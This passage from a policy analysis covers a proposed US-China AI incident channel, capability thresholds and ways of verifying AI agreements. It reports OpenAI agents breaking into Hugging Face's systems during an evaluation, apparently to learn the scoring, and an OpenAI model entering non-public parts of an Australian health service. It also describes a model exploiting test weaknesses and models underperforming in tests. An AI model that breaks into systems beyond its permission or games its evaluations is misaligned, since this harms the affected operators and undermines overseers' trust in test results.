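The US and Chinese governments have published almost no details of how the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September will work. Bessent has said that either government will be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. InfoCom and EconoTimes point out that this doesn't settle what counts as serious, what information the sides would share, who would staff the line or what the receiver must do. Neither government has published a deadline for alerts or an opening date for the line. They may have settled some of these points in private, but companies can't prepare to report incidents under rules they haven't seen.

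The main dispute will probably be whether alerts are compulsory. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November.

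A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, but the receiver can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened or that the other side has chosen not to report it. A compulsory channel with a vague trigger would lead to repeated accusations. The nuclear accident convention that governments drafted within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster suggests a compromise. It requires a state to notify others when a release of radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. An AI equivalent would require a warning when a system is out of its operator's control and may have reached networks in the other country, while all other reports could stay voluntary.

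### The Hugging Face attack as a test

An attack in July 2026 shows how much depends on the wording of the trigger. Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models from developers around the world, many of them Chinese. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

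The earliest realistic day for an alert was therefore 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Before then, nobody who could have sent one knew whose system was responsible. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, OpenAI would have told CAISI, and the State Department would have written to China's foreign ministry. On 16 July, the American government could have reported at most that a widely used platform had been attacked and that the cause was unknown.

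The US government might still not have sent anything. The attack was a discrete event and the agents' behaviour was certainly unexpected, but it is much less clear that the attack endangered life or property in a way that required a large-scale response. Both companies were American, and the episode was embarrassing. With a voluntary channel and that definition, an American official could easily have decided that the attack was a domestic affair.

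The narrower duty to warn about a loss of control would more likely have applied, because in the first hours OpenAI could hardly have ruled out that the agents had reached other networks. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into a platform full of American models, American officials would have wanted to hear about it from Beijing the same day. If a Chinese security team had found OpenAI's agents on a Chinese server on 12 July, it would have seen an attack from a leading American AI company and had nobody to ask about it.

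A bilateral line would miss incidents like one in June 2026, when, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. The incident crossed a border but did too little damage to meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, and Australia's government had the best reason to want a warning. Elmgren and Koh would start with two countries because a small group has fewer competing agendas, and leave room to add others later. In the meantime, the network of government testing institutes could share such warnings among its members.

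### The maritime talks as a model

An incident line handles emergencies, but governments also have work to do before and after them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren, also from IAPS, propose a standing body for this work. It would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set procedures for alerts and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce the body in phases. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

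Godek and Elmgren adapt the structure from talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998, after a tense encounter between an American aircraft carrier and a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea in 1994. Officers from both sides meet regularly under the agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope, and when both sides see some value in them.

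The record supports only part of this. When an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the two countries' military consultations did nothing to resolve the crisis, and the special meeting on the collision came five months later. The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the talks. The Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid accidents, while the Chinese wanted the US to stop its surveillance near their coast. AI talks could easily have the same problem, with one side wanting to discuss incidents and the other chips.

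China has also used the talks to show displeasure. In December 2020 its officers did not appear for a scheduled video meeting after a quarrel over the agenda. In August 2022 it cancelled the talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, and they did not resume until April 2024. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The suspension can't explain all of this increase, which began earlier, but it halted meetings where officers might have discussed the interceptions.

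The consultations have always resumed, though. A working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and a separate crisis communications group met in Washington earlier that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries are still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress has been slow, partly because officials in the American administration disagree with each other.

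So the maritime talks are a good model for making a forum last, but a poor one for handling a crisis. An AI body that copies them should separate its meetings from its alert line, with a written rule that cancelling the meetings does not close the line. China could still refuse to answer, but doing so to punish Washington would make little sense, because the warning would be about China's own networks.

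### What unofficial talks add

Unofficial talks can go on when official ones stop. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early rounds, which included former officials, military officers and technical experts from both sides. Much of the work is unglamorous, such as agreeing on what terms mean in English and Chinese. Writing the definitions that the official channel lacks would be similar work.

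Participants have claimed some credit for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Their claim is plausible because they had been discussing limits on military AI for five years and some had access to senior officials. But a simpler explanation is that the United States, Britain and France had each made the same commitment by 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to follow. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials see the request as harmless, which would be a useful contribution but is very hard to prove.

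The International Dialogues on AI Safety differ in that their main product is a public statement. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and later ones met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. A few dozen scientists and governance experts talk in private for several days, negotiate a short statement and sign it in their own names. Signatories have included Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua.

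Prominent scientists in China are unlikely to sign a public statement that would anger their government, so the statements they do sign give a rough idea of what Beijing will tolerate, though not of what it will accept as a binding commitment. The same people also tend to attend many of these meetings, and they may come to agree with one another more than with officials at home.

The most practical use of such talks for a designer is to prepare the parts of the channel that officials haven't published. Former officials and engineers from both countries could run the Hugging Face case as an exercise, fill in the alert form and see where they disagree. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and an exercise based on a public case would meet that condition.

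### Whether talking helps the other side

Critics object that China can use talks to gain time. They argue that its laboratories catch up while officials discuss definitions, and that Washington hesitates to tighten export controls for fear of disrupting the talks. The United States has so far made no visible concession in order to talk, which weakens the objection. It restricted chips in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and the Chinese still met. An incident channel doesn't require either side to slow down, so China has little to gain by prolonging the negotiations.

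A dialogue can also cause a more worrying kind of delay, because it lets both governments show that they are doing something about AI risk and so makes it easier to put off doing anything else. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November, and the public still can't find out what would set off an alert. It would help if the two governments committed to publishing the trigger and the alert form by a fixed date, or explaining why they had not.

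The other objection is that talks leak information. An official who explains how the United States tests a dangerous model also reveals what it can detect and what it might miss. Former American officials reply in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Chinese officials could say the same about what they learn from the Americans. If both sides are only there to collect intelligence, each will send people who know as little as possible.

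The risk depends on what passes through the channel. An alert that a system is loose, with the time and the networks affected, gives away little that the receiver wouldn't soon discover anyway. Test results reveal more, and details of how a model was trained or how it broke in reveal still more. The sides can begin with alerts and stop there if they want to. Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence and questions of blame out of the channel. That restriction is worth having, even though the receiver will sometimes have an obvious question that the sender isn't allowed to answer.

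## Putting capability thresholds on the agenda

Unlike an incident alert, which reports something that has already gone wrong, a capability threshold is supposed to trigger a duty as soon as a system becomes able to cause serious harm. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would help to define thresholds for advanced AI, but governments still haven't agreed on a number. They differ over how much risk to accept, but measurement is at least as big a problem, because two competent testers can examine the same model and reach different conclusions about whether it has crossed a threshold.

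### Four kinds of threshold

The best-known compute threshold, in the EU's AI Act, is 10²⁵ operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it. This affects developers of free and open-source models, for example, because the documentation duties in the EU's code of practice exempt those models unless they pose systemic risk, according to Future of Life Institute's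 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Compute thresholds suit a negotiation between rivals because developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. But compute is a crude guide to danger. Better training methods let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system is too dangerous (1.20), but were most divided over whether some thresholds should use compute at all. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using it to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it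 (0.79), so a forum that includes companies should expect this disagreement.

OpenAI's cyber levels are an example of a capability threshold. Under the framework the company published in 2025, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, quotes the framework's requirement to then "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Because such a threshold targets the ability that worries people, governments find it easier to defend in public than a count of operations. But somebody has to test for the ability, and the parties have to accept the test.

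A risk threshold is a stated probability of a stated harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Governments could agree on a risk threshold for AI while disagreeing about which tests to run, because it describes only the outcome they want to avoid. But the risk is hard to estimate. Suppose governments accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that a given model enables an attack that kills thousands of people. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000 if 20 groups a year would try, or one in 200,000 if 200 would. Nobody knows the number of groups, and no test can measure a change that small. On average, the surveyed experts rated a strict rule against deploying any system above a risk threshold at exactly zero.

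Aviation and nuclear specialists discussed this problem with AI developers at the Paris summit, in a session that Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD organised. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants thought AI systems were too new and too general for numerical risk thresholds like aviation's, although some replied that nuclear power was also new when that industry began to discuss thresholds. A risk threshold is probably more useful as a reason for choosing a particular capability threshold, and testers then measure the capability.

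A red line is an outright ban. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposed five. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these. The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

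Each of the five lines bans either an action or an ability. The one on power bans an action, while the one on cyberattacks bans an ability, since no system "should be able to" carry them out. A developer can obey a ban on an action by adding safeguards, but to obey a ban on an ability it has to withdraw every model that has the ability. Some models may already be able to carry out the cyberattacks the line describes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and whether they crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as "serious financial losses". At their fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the same group of scientists concentrated on preparation. They warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and they gave priority to protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening safeguards (Tsinghua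 University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

The Global Call has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. With weeks to go, they have not. The campaign endorses no particular line but offers examples. Like the World Economic Forum (2025), it divides them into uses of AI and behaviours of AI systems. One example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Since a controlled release would be allowed, this is in effect a capability threshold with a duty to add controls.

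The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of its workshops. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because The Future Society, one of the two organisations that run the campaign, has published a list of seven. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) adds human rights and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and says that the specific lines did not have full consensus.

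Red lines suit heads of government because a leader can state one in a sentence that the public will understand. They are easiest to agree on when nobody wants to do what they forbid, such as handing control of nuclear launches to AI. Capability thresholds work better for abilities that companies are already building and selling, because the parties can agree on requirements short of a ban for systems that cross them.

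### What ministers and companies promised in Seoul

The main diplomatic text on thresholds is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). In it, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They said they would work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

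This is a risk threshold with no number. It also depends on safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could stay below the threshold if its developer controlled access well enough. That makes the text easier for companies to accept, but testers must judge the safeguards as well as the model.

The ministers named two AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattacks, which have since become the most urgent case. Limiting the weapons capability to non-state actors was prudent, because a government is more willing to discuss what terrorists might do with a model than what its own armed forces might do.

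Companies went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to say at what point severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them. If it could not keep the risk below that point, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government added that companies would take advice on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company could therefore set its own threshold and judge whether it had crossed that threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

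### What later summits did with the wording

The governments' deadline passed in Paris without a joint proposal. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it left thresholds out. Experts did more of the promised work than ministers. The survey by Schuett and colleagues, some of whom worked at the OECD, was under way within months of Seoul but appeared in August 2025, half a year after the deadline. The experts agreed on what thresholds should be like but not on how to set one, which was the main question.

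The Delhi declaration of February 2026 contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Seoul wording lasted better in company policies and the EU's code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published safety policies, out of the twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments at the time of the count. The EU code asks developers of the most capable models to define measurable risk levels in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached.

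That last requirement is worth copying because it makes a developer say in advance what would worry it. The summits could still return to the subject without making a new promise. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which host in 2027 and 2028, both joined the Seoul statement, and either could put the overdue proposals on the programme.

### Why one company's "Critical" has no equivalent at another

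A forum that wants a threshold quickly might borrow one from the AI companies, but their scales do not match. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels for cyber abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets formal thresholds for other dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, and has no level that corresponds to OpenAI's Critical. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical for cyber, that rating could not be converted to Anthropic's scale.

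If governments agreed that a duty begins when a model reaches its developer's top cyber level, OpenAI would have that duty for Astra, but Anthropic could build a model with identical abilities and not have it. Each company would also have a reason to remove a level or define it more narrowly. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the announcement and restricted its most powerful cyber functions. The release is compatible with the rule about halting development if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by then, which is also for OpenAI to judge.

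Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind expects its levels to "evolve over time" but gives few details of how. Meta considers how far a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which could make its threshold depend on competitors' models. If another company released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique, even though there would then be two such models.

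Companies could harmonise their definitions, as the Global Call recommends. Each would then have to accept a definition that might cover its own current model but not a rival's. Governments face much the same problem with each other. Of all the survey's statements, experts most firmly rejected the one that would let companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). They also leaned against letting governments set them alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, researchers and affected groups (1.08).

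### A threshold that depends on how testers score cheating

A common definition isn't enough if the parties can score the same test in different ways. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ because METR scored the model's cheating in different ways. The model sometimes exploited a weakness in the test instead of doing the work, and counting this as failure gives the lowest value, while counting it as success gives the highest.

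If a treaty required joint testing of every model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the strictest scoring and covered under the other two. The developer would argue that a model that cheated has not shown it can do the task. A government might answer that a model that can cheat on a test is still a concern, and that it might have done the task honestly if it had tried. Both arguments are reasonable, so the parties should agree on the scoring method before they know whose model it will affect.

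A lower threshold of 10 hours would avoid this dispute because all three values exceed it. But other recent models exceed it too, so the duty would apply to much of the industry at once. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so governments should not attach a heavy duty to a threshold above that level, such as 50 hours.

### Why ten runs are too few

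Even when everyone agrees on the scoring, chance can make a model appear to be on the wrong side of a threshold. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, one model completed a simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10. If a duty begins at a success rate of 50%, the first model seems to be above the threshold and the second below it.

The tests do not support that conclusion. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 26% to 88% for the first model and 7% to 65% for the second, so both intervals include 50%. If both models really succeeded about 45% of the time, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in about a quarter of such comparisons.

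The outcome therefore depends on which side has to prove its case:

| The duty begins if... | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| the observed rate is above 50% | Yes | No |
| the whole interval is above 50% | No | No |
| any part of the interval is above 50% | Yes | Yes |
| the model succeeds even once | Yes | Yes |

Under the second rule, the regulator must prove that a model is over the threshold. Developers then have a reason to test as little as possible, because a few runs can rarely prove that. The third rule requires the developer to prove that its model is under the threshold, which is roughly what the Beijing scientists wanted when they put the onus on developers, and it gives the developer a reason to test more. With 10 runs, a model is exempt from the duty only if it succeeds no more than once. With 30 runs it can succeed up to 9 times, and with 100 runs up to 39 times.

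More runs narrow the interval slowly. A model that kept succeeding 60% of the time would need about 110 runs before the whole interval was above 50%. That many runs is feasible for a short test but expensive for a simulated attack that takes an agent days.

The last rule in the table ignores the success rate. This is sensible for some dangers, because an attacker can try again, but it makes the number of runs part of the threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 100. A text that uses "able to" without giving a number of runs could mean 10 or 100.

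### Joint tests by government institutes

Members of the network of government AI testing institutes have run several joint tests, which are the nearest thing to a common measure. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean experts led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that covered its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in different languages. They chose modest subjects because the purpose was to compare methods.

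Singapore led the second exercise, which examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered five kinds of harm, including violent crime and breaches of privacy, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and the AI grader did not always agree with the human graders. A model could therefore pass a test in English but fail it in another language, and its result could also depend on whether a person or an AI graded the answers.

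The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The participants considered the testing methods too immature to support many conclusions about the models, so they used tasks from public tests and concentrated on how to run such tests properly. As a result, the exercise produced no score that a treaty could use.

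The network's membership is also poorly suited to a deal between rivals. China has never belonged to it, and the United States is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. Most of the institutes also could not impose duties on anyone. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers. They also report a criticism that close relations with companies could affect the institutes' impartiality. Funding was uneven too, with about £100 million committed to the British institute, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

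The use of open models is the most useful thing to borrow. American and Chinese testers could each download the same open model, run the same tasks in their own countries and exchange only their scores, so neither side would have to show the other a secret system. If the scores differed, the testers could trace the difference to the prompts, tools or grading and write a rule to remove it. By the end, they would know how far apart two honest measurements can be, and a threshold's margin should be based on that figure.

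### What a threshold clause has to settle

The text has to say who measures. Companies know their models best but have an obvious interest in the result, and the experts' second-strongest agreement in the whole survey was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They preferred accredited outside testers (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). Between rivals, though, neither government is likely to let the other's testers near an unreleased model. A more realistic arrangement is for each government's own institute to test the models developed in its country with a common method and send the other side the result. (Whether the other side can believe that result is a question of verification.)

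The test method has to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the computing time. A model with good software, several attempts and a lot of computing time will do better than the same model answering a single prompt, so a developer that may choose the set-up can choose a weak one. The parties also have to decide whether the tester switches the safeguards off. A clause about release can use a test with safeguards on, which shows what a customer could do, but a clause about protecting the model from theft needs a test with safeguards off, which shows what someone who stole the model could do.

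The next agenda item is what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold. The experts supported telling an independent public body (1.16) and adding safeguards (1.23) more strongly than pausing development and deployment when adequate safeguards are impossible (0.83). People from companies were much less keen than others on telling a public body (0.50 against 1.33). The heavier the duty, the more certain the measurement should be. A false alarm that leads to a notification wastes a few hours of work, but one that leads to a pause could make a company lose its position in the market.

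A clause could use the same test to trigger both a notification and a pause. A developer would notify its government unless the tests showed that the success rate was below 50%, and would pause only if they showed that it was above 50%. Under this rule, both models in the British tests would require a notification, but neither would require a pause. Further runs would then determine whether anything more was necessary. The parties would argue less about exactly where to set the threshold, because crossing it would at first require only a notification. An incident channel needs a separate trigger because it concerns what a system has done.

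Finally, the threshold will need revision, perhaps before the agreement takes effect. A time horizon that starts at 11.3 hours and doubles every four months passes 50 hours in less than nine months, well within the gap between the Delhi and Geneva summits. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. An American order of 2023 set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, but a new president rescinded the order. A forum needs a threshold that is as easy to adjust as the EU's but harder to abolish than the American one.

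The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good precedent for updating thresholds. If consensus fails, its members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them. A government joining an AI agreement with the same rule would give up its veto over the threshold. It would be more likely to accept this if the vote could change only the threshold and any heavier duty still needed its consent.

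### The case for vague wording, and the case against

Diplomats often prefer a word such as "severe" to a number, for good reasons. Governments with different fears can all accept the word, whereas they can see at once whose models a number would cover. A general phrase can also cover a danger that nobody foresaw. Under the Seoul wording, for example, a government can treat cyberattacks as a severe risk even though the ministers did not name them.

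Developers can also evade a precise limit by training a model to stop just short of it, or by splitting one large training run into several that each stay below it. The experts recognised this danger (1.20), and they only weakly supported requiring numerical limits at all (0.62). Publishing every detail of a test for biological weapons would also help people who want to build them.

The case against vague wording is that nobody can tell whether a party has kept its promise. European governments can agree to give notice of military exercises above a certain number of troops because both sides can count soldiers. Severity has no comparable measure, so each government will judge its own companies' models acceptable and its rival's unacceptable. The experts rated the ability of outsiders to verify a threshold above every other statement in the survey (1.56). Vagueness also does the most harm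 in an emergency, because a government that must respond quickly to a dangerous model will first have to argue about what the wording means.

Vague wording is acceptable in the main text if the same text specifies who will make it precise and by when. The EU's law pairs a general phrase, "systemic risk", with a number and an authority that can change the number. The Seoul ministers had a general phrase and an ambition to produce proposals, but they put nobody in charge of producing them. They could have asked the OECD to draft a threshold and agreed that its draft would apply from the opening of the Paris summit unless they replaced it. Ministers who wanted to avoid the subject in Paris would then have had to propose another number or openly vote the draft down.

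## Putting verification on the agenda

If the United States and China each test their own companies' models and exchange the results, each government still has to decide whether to believe the other. A low score could mean that a model is harmless, that the testers didn't try hard, or that the company keeps a stronger model elsewhere. Some ways to tell these apart already exist, but most show where computers are and how much power they use rather than what a model can do.

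### What another government could check

The size and location of large data centres are the easiest things to check, because the centres need big buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is harder to check how much computation the chips have done, and harder still to check what kind, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

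To verify testing before release, an inspector needs to know that the developer released the same model it tested and that the tests were demanding. Security measures, such as limits on who can copy a model, are simple to inspect on site. But a list of their weaknesses would help a thief steal the model, so few governments will want a rival to write one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, says inspectors must confirm both that a country's declarations are true and that they leave nothing out. Omissions are harder to rule out, because the missing work could have been done during unexplained hours at a known data centre or at a site nobody has found. The paper also notes that a country might follow a technical rule perfectly and still build something dangerous if the negotiators chose the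 wrong rule.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can confirm, while AI has no equivalent way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different warheads. No instrument can yet distinguish a dangerous AI model from a safe one. The objection is much weaker against rules about chips and electricity, because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity.

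### Records, satellites and chip factories

Any system of checks would probably start with declarations, in which each government lists its large data centres, the chips in them and its companies' biggest training runs. Inspectors would still need to verify these declarations, but they would have specific claims to test. Governments have not got much further than this at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and had no independent way to confirm them.

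Companies that rent out computing power already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by readiness and considers these records usable now. But the records don't cover companies that own their data centres, and a customer can divide its work between several providers.

Software can also distinguish training from other work. In tests on ten kinds of model it was right 95% of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy produces many false alarms when large training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag 95 of those runs along with 495 other jobs.

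*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. It also describes a search by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better. Epoch identified the owners of many more chips from sales records. It traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China, which left about 3.4 million with small companies or unknown owners.

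Power data help to find a computing site but reveal little about what it is computing, because climate simulations, like AI training, use a lot of electricity for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could therefore record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working even if dangerous training eventually needs only a few chips, because it tracks each chip individually. The registry would miss chips already sold, and it needs cooperation from every country with an advanced factory. American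 export controls give China a strong reason to build its own factories, so the registry would be easier to start now than in ten years.

### Inspectors, employees and measuring devices

Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that data centre inspections could often replace them. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

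*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI proposal, goes much further. It would have countries gather their AI chips in monitored facilities, and operators would switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not establish. Inspectors can easily verify that a data centre is switched off, but shutting it down is also the most expensive check anyone has proposed, and armed forces that use AI chips are very unlikely to accept it.

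Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. These need little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. A government can lower that chance further by watching its engineers closely. Whistleblowing would therefore probably reveal more about American companies than about Chinese ones, which is awkward for a treaty between the two countries.

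The other three layers use devices:

- Features built into the chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps could copy the data that pass between chips, so that a trusted computer can compare them with what the operator declared.
- Sensors could measure power use, from which inspectors estimate how much computation a site has done in total.

With the sensors, an inspector can compare the computation a site could have done with the jobs it declared. Suppose a site could have carried out 10²⁶ operations in a given period and its declared jobs account for 9 × 10²⁵. The gap is 10²⁵ operations, which equals the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the estimate of the site's total could be wrong by 10%, the inspector can't tell whether the gap is an error or a secret training run. Inspectors would also rerun small parts of the declared jobs on computers they trust, to confirm that the jobs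 were real.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such devices with a neutral data centre that could test a model without revealing it.

1. As the developer trains the model, the hardware produces a commitment, a short string of characters that it computes from the model's file. Nobody can work back from the string to the model, but any change to the model would change the string.
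2. The two governments jointly build and guard a data centre for sensitive tests.
3. The developer sends the model there in encrypted form, and the other government sends tests that the developer hasn't seen.
4. The data centre computes the string again to confirm that it has the right model, runs the tests and releases only the results.

This would show whether the testers had the right model and keep the developer from preparing for the tests. It would not stop a model from performing worse in a test than in use, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem. Each side would also have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the building.

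### How long the missing parts would take

Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused effort, while new features on the chip would take several years. They expect governments to be able to verify rules about data centres "within a few years" if they try seriously. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

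| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Available now | Governments and companies report on themselves |
| Billing records | Available now (Ansari) | They leave out companies with their own data centres |
| Satellites and power data | Available now for large sites | They don't show what the chips are doing |
| Chip registry | Feasible while a few firms dominate production (Koopmanschap and Barten) | It misses chips already sold |
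| Inspections | Available once governments grant access | They expose commercial and military secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed (Baker and colleagues) | A small, loyal team can stay silent |
| Network taps and sensors | Perhaps several months to build (Harack and colleagues) | Nobody has tested them against a determined state |
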